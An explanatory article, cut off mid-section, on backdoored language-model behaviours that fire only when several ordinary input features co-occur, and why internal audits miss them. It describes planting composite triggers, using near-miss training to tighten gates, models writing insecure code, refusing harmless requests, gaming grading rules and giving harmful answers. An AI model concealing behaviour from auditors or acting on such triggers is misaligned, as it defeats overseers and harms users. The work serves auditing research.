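# Hidden model behaviors that require several ordinary features at once, and how audits can look for them

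## What are conjunction-gated behaviors and internal audits?

A conjunction-gated behavior is something an AI model does only when several features of its input occur together. Each feature can be common, and the model behaves normally when only one is present. In AI auditing, people examine a finished model for unwanted behavior, usually before its developer releases it. Most audits of language models consist of sending the model many prompts and reading the replies, so they cover only the situations that an auditor can anticipate. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) set out to get around this limit in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

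An internal audit also examines the numbers the model computes while producing its reply. This is of limited help when a behavior depends on a combination of features, because those numbers, like the replies, come only from the prompts the auditor chose.

Researchers in this area usually trace the problem to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave on a cue. The behavior survived the standard safety training of the time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) recounts that adversarial training, which confronts a model with prompts meant to provoke the bad behavior, could even teach the model to hide its cue better.

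### Features, conditions and the gate

Here, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as the language of a request, its topic, or the job a user claims to have. A condition is a feature that must be present for the hidden behavior to appear.

A hypothetical coding assistant includes a security check wherever one belongs, except when a request is in Portuguese, concerns cloud configuration and mentions a deadline. In this example, each of the three conditions occurs in 5% of the prompts the assistant receives. No known product behaves this way, but the example is useful because the conditions are so ordinary.

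Let f1(x) equal 1 when prompt x is in Portuguese and 0 otherwise, and define f2 (cloud configuration) and f3 (a deadline) in the same way. Let B(x) equal 1 when the assistant omits the check. Then B(x) = 1 if and only if f1(x) AND f2(x) AND f3(x). For a behavior with k conditions, the general form is

B(x) = f1(x) AND f2(x) AND … AND fk(x).

Each term is 0 or 1, so AND works like multiplication, and the expression is 0 if any term is 0. The gate is the computation inside the model that performs this check.

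| Portuguese | Cloud configuration | Deadline | Security check |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | included |
| yes | no | no | included |
| no | yes | no | included |
| no | no | yes | included |
| yes | yes | no | included |
| yes | no | yes | included |
| no | yes | yes | included |
| yes | yes | yes | **omitted** |

Seven of the eight rows look normal. Six of those are near misses, which meet some but not all of the conditions. An auditor who tests Portuguese, cloud configuration and deadlines separately will find the check in place each time and may reasonably rule out all three. Random prompts do little better, since only about one in 8,000 falls in the last row if the conditions occur independently.

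The trigger is whatever in the input sets off a hidden behavior, which here means the full set of conditions. A backdoor is a behavior that someone deliberately trained into the model and tied to a trigger. Conditional behavior can also arise by accident. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an investigation of this behavior found faulty training data, in which translated prompts were paired with untranslated replies.

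A truth table is an idealization, because a trained model may sometimes fail to respond to its trigger or respond to a near miss. The false activation rate measures how often the behavior appears when the full trigger is absent. Haselhorst and colleagues built a test model, which has a known hidden behavior so that researchers can try out audit methods on it. This model responds with a Voldemort quotation when a prompt expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Calm questions about the books and obsession with another franchise are near misses. Early in training, the model misfired on a significant fraction of inputs without the trigger. In their tests at the end of training, it responded to the trigger every time and had a false activation rate of zero.

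### What an internal audit does

The auditor runs the model on a chosen set of prompts, called the probing data, and records its activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that a model produces between reading words and writing them. There is more reason to inspect them as models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted toward monitoring tools that inspect activations.

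People can't interpret raw activations directly, so auditors use tools such as probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property from the activations, such as whether the prompt is in Portuguese. Training it requires labeled examples, so auditors must already have thought of the property. Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s, when researchers used them to test whether facts such as sentence length could be recovered from a network's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information alone. This caution applies to the coding assistant because a probe for Portuguese would succeed on almost any multilingual model, with or without a gate.

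A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of properties in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions from a body of recorded activations, then rewrites each new activation x as a short weighted sum of dictionary entries:

x ≈ b + h1·d1 + h2·d2 + … + hn·dn.

Here b is a constant, each d is a dictionary entry, and each h is the strength of that entry on this input. Nearly all the strengths are zero, so a reader has only a handful of active entries to interpret. People commonly interpret an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which can produce what *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls interpretability illusions. The dictionary can also have gaps, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe as unpredictable.

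The probing data can be very small. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran their sparse autoencoders on 50 generic prompts. At each word or word fragment, they kept the 50 most active dictionary entries, then discarded the positions where those entries did not share a theme. Two of their other internal tools also used 50 generic prompts.

Some auditors also examine the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training leaves behind, because the gate must be somewhere in them even if no prompt ever triggers it. But it is hard to identify there. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that large weights can join components that never interact on the data, which suggests a function where there may be none. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the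 two features were never active together. An auditor who found a strong link between "Portuguese" and "deadline" would have trouble telling whether it was a gate or one of these unused connections.

### The computation that never ran

Probes and sparse autoencoders describe only the computation a model performs on the probing data. If those data never contain the full combination of features, the model never performs the computation that triggers the behavior, and the recorded activations contain no trace of the omitted check.

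Suppose the coding assistant's auditor has a few prompts in Portuguese, a few about cloud configuration, and a few that mention a deadline, but none that combine all three. The sparse autoencoder may well have an accurate feature for each condition. Any competent assistant would have the same features, and in this one they accompany normal replies, so they give the auditor no reason for suspicion. Prompts that meet only some of the conditions may still leave a faint trace, depending on how the network computes AND, but the auditor would have to recognize it without ever having seen the behavior it belongs to.

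*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this situation. It used Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor. After a fixed, rare phrase, the model continues an English text in French or German up to 99% of the time. To approximate an auditor who does not know the phrase, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on text with the phrase removed.

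Partway through the 8-billion-parameter model, strengthening a single entry from the resulting dictionaries made the model continue ordinary English prompts in French 91% of the time. Strengthening another entry made it continue them in German 93% of the time. The researchers then gave the model prompts that did contain the phrase and replaced its activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions of them. The model now switched to French only 16% of the time and never switched to German. One plausible explanation is that the dictionaries had learned the target languages but had no entries for the signal that the phrase produces inside the model.

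At a later layer, the reconstruction preserved most of the switching, and deleting selected entries cut it from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. But the researchers selected those entries using prompts that contained the phrase, which an auditor who didn't know the phrase could not have done. They conclude that finding the route from trigger to behavior still requires comparisons that include the trigger. Their trigger was a fixed phrase, not a combination of common features, so the experiment supports the point about missing data but doesn't show what a distributed gate would look like.

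### Passwords and single rare conditions

A fixed phrase of this kind works like a password. Ordinary prompts practically never contain it, so an auditor is even less likely to stumble on it than on the Portuguese deadline request. But a reader who sees the phrase in a prompt can easily tell that it doesn't belong there. Internal tools can detect it too. When Antoun and colleagues included the phrase in the training text, they found single dictionary entries that separated prompts with the phrase from other text almost perfectly.

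The coding assistant's full trigger has no such mark. It looks like a message from an engineer in Lisbon who needs a server running by Friday. Someone could read the whole exchange in a log and notice nothing wrong unless they happened to check whether anything was missing from the code.

A combination of ordinary features is in one respect easier to find than a password. Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts close in meaning to a trigger can also produce unusual activations, which an auditor can use as leads. They expect this advantage to disappear when the trigger is an arbitrary string.

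Other behaviors depend on a single rare condition. Many published test models are of this type or use passwords. Those in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), for example, respond to a rare token, a type of opening or a specific subject area. Kane and colleagues trained five models that misbehave only when the developer's standing instructions indicate that replies go out without review. That one condition was enough to hide the misbehavior from ordinary testing. The researchers tried ten known techniques for eliciting hidden behavior, with 100 replies per technique from each model, and the five models showed signs of it no more often than five clean counterparts.

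A single condition that holds in one prompt in 8,000 is just as hard to hit by random sampling as an equally rare conjunction. The two differ when an auditor tests a list of suspicious features one at a time. If the behavior depends on a single condition and the list includes it, one of the tests will trigger the behavior. If the behavior requires a conjunction, none of the tests will trigger it, even when the list includes every one of the conditions.

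### Three tasks for an auditor

"Finding" a hidden behavior can mean three things, and a method may manage one of them and fail at the others.

**Detecting that something is hidden.** For the coding assistant, this would mean establishing that the model does something odd around Portuguese requests about cloud systems, without knowing what. Haselhorst and colleagues look for hidden behaviors by ranking prompts according to how far a suspect model's activations depart from those of a reference model that the auditor believes to be clean. A person must then work out what the top-ranked prompts have in common. In the detection method of Kane and colleagues, the auditor already suspects a particular behavior and tests whether the model has it, without needing to know when it appears.

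**Naming the behavior** means saying, for example, that the assistant omits security checks. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by building 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors among them and letting an AI agent investigate each model and submit ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess captures the behavior, even if it leaves out the circumstances in which the behavior appears. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generates varied text for the model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Success rates for gated behaviors would probably be lower, because several of the behaviors tested, such as flattery, show up in ordinary replies. In a harder test by Anthropic, an auditor had to name the single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a tool that turns activations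 into readable text, and less than 3% of the time without it.

The auditor must now name all three conditions: Portuguese, cloud configuration and a deadline. If the conditions are independent, an answer with only the first two would predict about twenty times as many omissions as actually occur. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors on a similar task. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labeled fields, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. In one example, the model decides to violate a safety policy because oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An AI auditor sees ten decisions and the output of one internal tool, then states a rule. The researchers check how well the rule predicts new decisions and whether it mentions the right fields.

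When the models gave no explanation of their decisions, or a false one, tools that estimate how strongly each field influences the answer improved those predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve them. But this setting is easier for the auditor in one respect than the coding assistant would be, because Zhong and colleagues balanced their rules so that each answer comes up roughly half the time, and ten random examples will nearly always include both.

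## Where have such behaviors been seen?

Most of the careful measurements come from behaviors that researchers planted. Someone who plants a trigger knows its conditions and can remove them one at a time, which makes the false activation rate easy to measure. Behaviors that nobody is known to have planted are closer to what auditors of commercial models worry about. But investigators have to infer the conditions for these behaviors, and one that seems to require several features may turn out to need only one.

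Some cases are only partly deliberate. Researchers train a model on flawed data to study one thing, and the model learns a condition they didn't choose.

### Planted triggers

In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split a trigger between a prompt's instruction, which asked the model to name the emotion in a sentence, and its input, which contained the sentence. The trigger required one common word in the instruction and another in the input. When both were present, the planted behavior was to answer "joy" whatever the sentence said.

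LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, answered "joy" to every prompt with the full trigger. The researchers also tried seven kinds of near miss, including one word alone, both words in the same part, and the two words swapped. The highest false activation rate was 2.06%. A clean version of the model wrongly answered "joy" to between 2.2% and 3.0% of the same prompts, so there is no sign in this test that the near misses had any effect.

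In a version for prompts that combine text with an image, the behavior depended less reliably on both cues being present. The image cue alone almost never triggered it, but the text cue alone in some cases triggered it more than 60% of the time.

*Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that makes a model refuse a harmless request when two cues appear in different user messages. Across several versions of the trigger, Mistral-7B refused in 79% to nearly 100% of conversations with both cues, and in at most 11% of those with only one.

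In one version, the cues were ordinary first names placed before the messages. Swapping the names made almost no difference. Using the same name twice triggered the refusal less than 0.3% of the time, so the refusal depended on the two specific names and not just on the number of cues.

In Llama-3-8B, a single cue set off the refusal up to 60% of the time. Some of these figures overstate the cue's effect, because the model also refused in many conversations with no cue. One version refused about 36% of the time without a cue, and a single cue raised this only to 38%. Another version almost never refused without a cue, but refused 44% of the time with one cue and 65% with both. A high false activation rate can therefore come from a model that responds to only some of the required cues, or from one that misbehaves regardless of cues. To tell which, a tester also needs to measure how often the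 model misbehaves with no cues present.

Tong and colleagues also tried a defense that removes the word with the most influence on the model's final activations, but Mistral-7B still refused about as often as before. The researchers attribute this to neither cue having much influence by itself.

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) found that the false activation rate of a planted behavior in Qwen-7B fell from 1.2% with one required word to 0.3% with two and 0.1% with four. They measured this on general queries, not on near misses.

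The conditions in these studies are mostly single words. Other planted triggers are more like the coding assistant's, such as a user's federal affiliation combined with a policy request, or a context with several AI agents.

### How exact are the gates?

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden behavior triggered by a meaning, which a user can phrase in many ways. The researchers modified two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, to draw something else when a prompt describes a particular scene. The scene combines a subject, an action, an object and a setting, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Paraphrases of the full description triggered the behavior essentially every time.

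The researchers then wrote 100 prompts for each way of leaving something out. The false activation rates were:

| Missing from the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Setting | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Three elements | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If the trigger strictly required every element, every row would be zero. The object is close to a true requirement, but SDXL still shows the behavior more than a third of the time when the subject is missing. Such partial triggering would help an auditor. If each prompt is an independent try, ten prompts that lack only the action have a 79% chance of triggering the behavior in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at least once. Prompts that lack two elements would almost never trigger it, so the auditor still has to get within one condition of the full trigger.

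Chen and colleagues also report much lower overall rates, 3.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.7% for SDXL. They measured these on fragments of the trigger descriptions, the kind of material they had used to teach the models when to behave normally. The rates in the table come from newly written prompts and are probably a better guide to what an auditor would encounter.

That part of the training mattered a great deal. Without it, incomplete descriptions set off the behavior 78% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% of the time in SDXL.

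Huang and colleagues saw the same thing in language models. They trained a version of LLaMA-7B without near misses, so every example of the planted behavior contained both trigger words and no example contained only one. The model responded to the full trigger, but it also responded to the input word alone 99.96% of the time. The instruction word alone had no visible effect. A rule based on one word fitted all the training examples, and the model had learned that simpler rule.

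Adding near misses with a single word to the training data fixed this fault. One word alone then set off the behavior only 2% to 3% of the time, about the rate of ordinary mistakes. But the training didn't cover two words in the wrong arrangement, and these still set off the behavior 44% of the time when both were in the instruction and 23% when both were in the input.

The number of training examples matters too. GPT-J-6B, another model in the study, was first trained on only a few examples, including near misses. It showed the behavior on 82% of full triggers and on 33% of prompts with only the instruction word. With more examples, those rates became 96% and 3%. An accidental behavior that comes from a handful of bad training examples might therefore also appear fairly often when only part of its trigger is present, which would make it easier to find.

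A model can also learn something between an AND rule and a one-word rule. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA 3.2-3B to misclassify text containing a certain two-word name, with no near misses in the training data. The full name produced the wrong label 87% of the time. One of its words alone did so 43% of the time, and the other 41%. Unrelated names did so about 20% of the time, which is the model's normal error rate.

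A simple calculation shows how much of this depends on the combination. If r is the rate of the behavior, the interaction between conditions A and B is

I = r(A and B) − r(A only) − r(B only) + r(neither).

The interaction is zero when the two effects add up. For a perfect gate it is 100 percentage points, because the behavior always appears with both conditions and never otherwise. For the two-word name it is 87 − 43 − 41 + 20 = 23 points. The words therefore reinforce each other, but an auditor who tried either one alone would have seen the error rate roughly double.

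### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive requests

The security company CrowdStrike reported a possible naturally occurring case in DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether irrelevant political details affect the security of the code the model writes.

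The researchers prepared 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security. They varied who the code was for in the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. The prompt could name a type of organization, a place or group, both, or neither. They ran every task five times with each of 121 such descriptions, which gave 30,250 replies per model. Another language model scored the security of the code. On 85 replies that a person had also scored, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

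When prompts had no added detail, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

In a broad sense, this is an interaction between a coding request and a political term. The task is the same with or without the term, but the coding request is a rather trivial condition, because the term can only lead to insecure code if someone asks for code. It would be more interesting to know whether "industrial control system" and "Tibet" have an effect together that they lack separately.

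CrowdStrike's page doesn't give the separate rates. One of them, 22.8% for an industrial control system with no political detail, appears in earlier CrowdStrike figures that The Washington Post reported and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeated. The other rate is still missing.

| | No place or group named | Based in Tibet |
|---|---|---|
| **No organization named** | 19% | not published |
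| **Industrial control system** | 22.8% | 27.2% |

If the missing rate is 23.4%, the effects of the two details add up and the interaction is zero. If Tibet alone has no effect, the interaction is 4.4 points. Either way, the interaction is tiny compared with those of the planted triggers.

The gap between 22.8% and 27.2% may also be noise. Each description received 250 replies, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable replies, and 22.8% is 57 if it comes from a run of the same size. If the replies are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, so the political terms probably matter. It is much less clear that they must appear with particular other features to have an effect.

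The cybersecurity newsletter Risky Business, in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected cherry-picking for a similar reason. It complained that CrowdStrike gave the rate for one very specific scenario but not for Tibet in other settings. CrowdStrike very likely has those rates, because its list of options includes "none" for both the organization and the place or group. The total also fits a complete grid of twelve general settings and nine political ones, plus thirteen named organizations by themselves (12 × 9 + 13 = 121).

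Tom's Hardware reports a larger effect for the Islamic State, with flaws in 42.1% of the code for an industrial control system. But the model refused 61% of requests on behalf of that group, so the rate covers only the requests it answered.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike combined many of the political terms in one prompt that asked for a complete web application. The model built a working site but left its administration panel open to anyone. Versions for a football fan club had much milder flaws. This comparison changes many features at once, so it can't show which were necessary.

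This evidence doesn't show whether anyone intended the behavior. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, raises that possibility in its title. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model specifically to write insecure code. It points out that Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values," and suggests that training the model to comply may have given it negative associations with certain names. Those associations could then have affected unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in other ways too.

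Deliberate training and accidental spillover could produce the same rates, so evidence of intent would have to come from the training data or from the people who chose it.

### Conditions that nobody chose

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced this kind of spillover in the laboratory and found that it can appear only when a certain condition is met. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were normal. They then asked it questions unrelated to cooking. The model gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user who was bored on a road trip.

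In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a version trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

The conditions came from how bad and good examples were distributed in the training data. Nobody had trained these models to behave badly on fishing trips or to give harmful advice inside Python strings. However, each case has only one known condition.

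One of the experiments produced a behavior with two conditions. Earlier researchers had trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a prompt asked for a particular answer format. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with inoculation prompting, a safety measure that adds a sentence requesting the unwanted behavior to the training prompts. The hope is that the model will learn to show the behavior only when that sentence is present. In this experiment, the sentence told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing.

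The safety measure changed the trigger from the format alone to the format and the sentence together. Without the measure, the format alone made models give their name as Hitler 31% of the time. With the measure, seven of the ten new models did so in at most 1% of replies when given only the format, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers supplied both the format and the sentence. They found nothing unusual without the format.

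The new trigger was broad enough that some models also adopted the Hitler persona when the sentence told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters, or told them to be funny when role-playing. The results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation sentence produced a much narrower trigger that only very similar wording set off.

In these experiments, good training examples limited where a bad behavior appeared. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that good examples can also bring out a behavior that was barely there before.

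Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a grading rule, each with a system prompt that asked for it. When they then asked unrelated questions under the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. In a second version, they replaced most of the bad examples with normal replies to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. That model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under the prompt that asked for gaming and 4.5% of the time under the ordinary one. The rates for the trained models are the highest each reached during training.

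Although the model had seen far fewer bad examples, it behaved worse, but only in one context. A new prompt that resembled the special one but didn't mention grading tricks produced a 9.5% rate of bad behavior, so again the behavior did not strictly require the special prompt.

This worked well only when the normal replies resembled the bad examples. Replacing those replies with general instructions gave a rate of 9.7% under the special prompt, and replacing them with math problems gave 6.0%. This suggests that the contrast matters more than the amount of good data.

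Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small statistical model. In the bad examples, the type of task always occurs together with the cue, so training can attribute the behavior to either one. Attributing it to the task takes a smaller change to the model. The behavior then stays invisible in ordinary conversation, where that type of task doesn't occur. Good examples of the same task without the cue rule out this explanation and leave the cue as the only one. The share of the behavior that the cue brings out in ordinary conversation is

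L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p is the number of bad examples and n_c is the number of good ones. The value q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the good tasks resemble the bad ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the cue, respectively, and a is much smaller than c.

When a is 50, c is 1,500 and n_p is 5,000, L is about 3% with no good examples and 76% with 100,000 closely matching ones. In an experiment of that size, the rate of the hidden behavior, answering in German, rose from 0% to 72%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so this agreement doesn't test the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why a very large number of bad examples sometimes works without any good ones.

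Huang and colleagues wrote the near misses in their study on purpose, but ordinary training data are full of them. Suppose a faulty batch of data taught the coding assistant to omit security checks, and every example in the batch happened to be in Portuguese, concern cloud configuration and mention a deadline. The rest of the data would contain plenty of good answers to Portuguese requests, to cloud requests and to requests with deadlines. Like the near misses in the study, these answers could together teach the model that no single feature explains the omission.

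This extension to three conditions is a guess, because Clarke and colleagues tested single cues, mostly in two small language models. If it is right, the developer could not rely on training a trial model on the faulty batch alone to catch the problem, because that model might show no sign of a behavior that appears once the batch is combined with the rest of the data.

### Why confirmed natural cases are rare

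Showing that a behavior needs two conditions requires measuring how often it occurs with both, with each one alone, and with neither. That makes four rates, and three conditions require eight. Researchers who plant a trigger usually measure most of these rates, but hardly anyone does so for behaviors that turn up in released models. One rate is missing for the DeepSeek-R1 result, so it is still unclear whether that behavior requires a combination of conditions. The measurements of the Hitler persona come closest to a complete set, but researchers planted one of its two conditions.

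Large prompt searches have found other strange behaviors in released models. These searches produce prompts that trigger a behavior, but each prompt has many features. Someone still has to remove the features one by one to learn which are necessary, and may stop after finding one that seems to explain the behavior.

People also tend to look for behaviors they already suspect. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases in DeepSeek-R1 were to some extent easy to anticipate, which made them easier to prove. Nobody has a comparable reason to suspect a behavior that appears only when Portuguese, cloud configuration and a deadline occur together. The small number of confirmed natural cases is therefore weak evidence that such behaviors are rare.

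## How does a network compute the gate, and what do internal tools see?

A single neuron can compute AND. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. If x1 and x2 equal 1 when their conditions hold and 0 otherwise, then

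ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

is a gate for two conditions. With neither condition, the total is −1 and the output is 0. With the first alone or the second alone, the total is 0 and so is the output. With both, the output is 1.

For k conditions, the bias is −(k − 1). The coding assistant's gate could therefore be ReLU(f1 + f2 + f3 − 2), which outputs 1 for a Portuguese request about cloud configuration with a deadline and 0 for the other seven rows of the truth table.

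### Hard and soft gates

That gate is hard, meaning that a prompt that meets two of the conditions produces the same output as one that meets none. The total before ReLU is 0 for the first prompt and −2 for the second, but an auditor would have to know which neuron to look at to see the difference.

Changing the bias to −1.5 makes the gate soft. In this table, both gates are scaled to output 1 for the full trigger.

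| Conditions met | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The soft gate leaks on near misses, but the leak may not affect the reply. If later layers ignore any signal below 0.5, the assistant includes the security check on every near miss and its false activation rate is zero, even though a third of the signal is present in the activations. Behavioral tests can't rule out such a leak. The near misses that Huang and colleagues tried on LLaMA-7B had no visible effect on its answers, but they could still have produced a partial signal inside the model.

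A soft gate is easier to audit because it responds partially when only some of its conditions are met. Methods that look for unusual activations on such inputs depend on this partial response, and so do methods that improve a prompt step by step. A perfectly hard gate's output doesn't change until every condition is met, so a search gets no sign that it is getting closer.

### Many gates in few neurons

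A network that used a separate neuron for each AND gate would need 499,500 neurons to cover every pair of a thousand features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how a layer can compute all these ANDs with far fewer neurons by sharing neurons among gates. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap.

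In this construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are present. To check whether a prompt is in Portuguese and mentions a deadline, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both features.

Suppose each neuron reads 5% of the features, and a prompt has two features other than Portuguese and the deadline. If the prompt is in Portuguese and mentions a deadline, every neuron in the average fires, and the average is about 1.1. If it is in Portuguese but doesn't mention a deadline, a neuron fires only when it also reads one of the two other features, and the average is about 0.1. If it has neither, a neuron fires only when it reads both of the other features, and the average is 0.0025.

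This gate is slightly soft, so a near miss gives a reading about forty times as high as an unrelated prompt does. Unfortunately for an auditor, the same is true of every pair of features, and the vast majority of pairs have nothing to do with any hidden behavior.

The example also shows why the construction requires sparse inputs, with only a few features present at once. With forty other features in the prompt, the near miss would give a reading of about 2, higher than the full trigger's earlier reading. Gates with three conditions work the same way, with a bias of −2 and denser connections so that enough neurons receive all three features.

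Hänni and colleagues proved that, for m features with one input each, the number of neurons needed to keep every error below ε grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √m/ε². The number of pairs grows as m², so when m is large enough, the network needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs.

The paper's abstract gives a different rate, m^(2/3). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that √m applies to a single layer that computes all pairs, while m^(2/3) applies to networks that chain many layers of logic and correct errors along the way.

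They also warn against using such formulas to estimate real sizes. For a million features, the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion. With an allowed error of 0.1, and ignoring any constant factor, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each pair of features.

The survey also reviews a limit from Adler and Shavit on networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. A design that can be set to compute any list of n ANDs needs at least about √(n log n) neurons per layer, while storing n features can take as few as about log n. This limits how many arbitrary ANDs a network can compute but doesn't rule out any particular one, so a large model has ample room for a hidden gate.

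Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable. An auditor could therefore build an accurate probe for "Portuguese and deadline" from a layer that has never been trained, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the combination. Shi and colleagues point out that showing that it does requires evidence from the model's later behavior, such as what happens when someone changes the signal.

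### What training produces

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Newgas (*Compressed Computation*, 2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, usually with three inputs active at a time. The networks learned to share neurons, but differently from the construction above.

Each neuron read all 100 inputs and used only two weights, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Neurons in group A give both inputs the positive weight, and those in group C give both the negative weight. Group B1 gives the positive weight only to the first input, and group B2 only to the second. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the groups respond as follows:

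| Inputs present | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On a near miss, group A responds, but one of the B groups responds equally strongly and the two cancel. The AND exists only in the weighted sum, not in any single neuron. Other active inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons.

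Every neuron contributed to every output, even in layers with enough neurons for each of the 4,950 pairs to have its own. Newgas offers two reasons. Spreading a computation out gives the network more neurons to average over, and weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, favors many small weights over a few large ones.

With ten or more active inputs, the networks tended to learn cruder solutions, especially when they had no more neurons than inputs. One of these was roughly 0.4 × (x1 + x2), which gives 0.4 for a near miss and 0.8 for both inputs. The interaction formula for the planted triggers gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 = 0 for this solution, so it is not a gate. A network with too few neurons for the features in its input may therefore learn a very leaky solution.

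The solution a network learns also depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on a related task in which a network had 50 neurons for 100 features. When training minimized the squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. When training minimized the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven shared neurons.

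Newgas trained these toy networks to compute every pair at once, while a backdoor may need only one combination. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that a gate has its own neuron. An auditor who examined the coding assistant neuron by neuron might find thousands of neurons that respond a little to Portuguese and a little to deadlines, as in any multilingual model.

### Gaps in the dictionary

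Sparse autoencoders exist because single neurons are so hard to interpret. Could one have an entry for the gate? That depends on its training data. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S,

where x is the recorded activation, x̂ is its reconstruction from dictionary entries, S measures how many entries are active or how strongly, and λ sets how much that counts.

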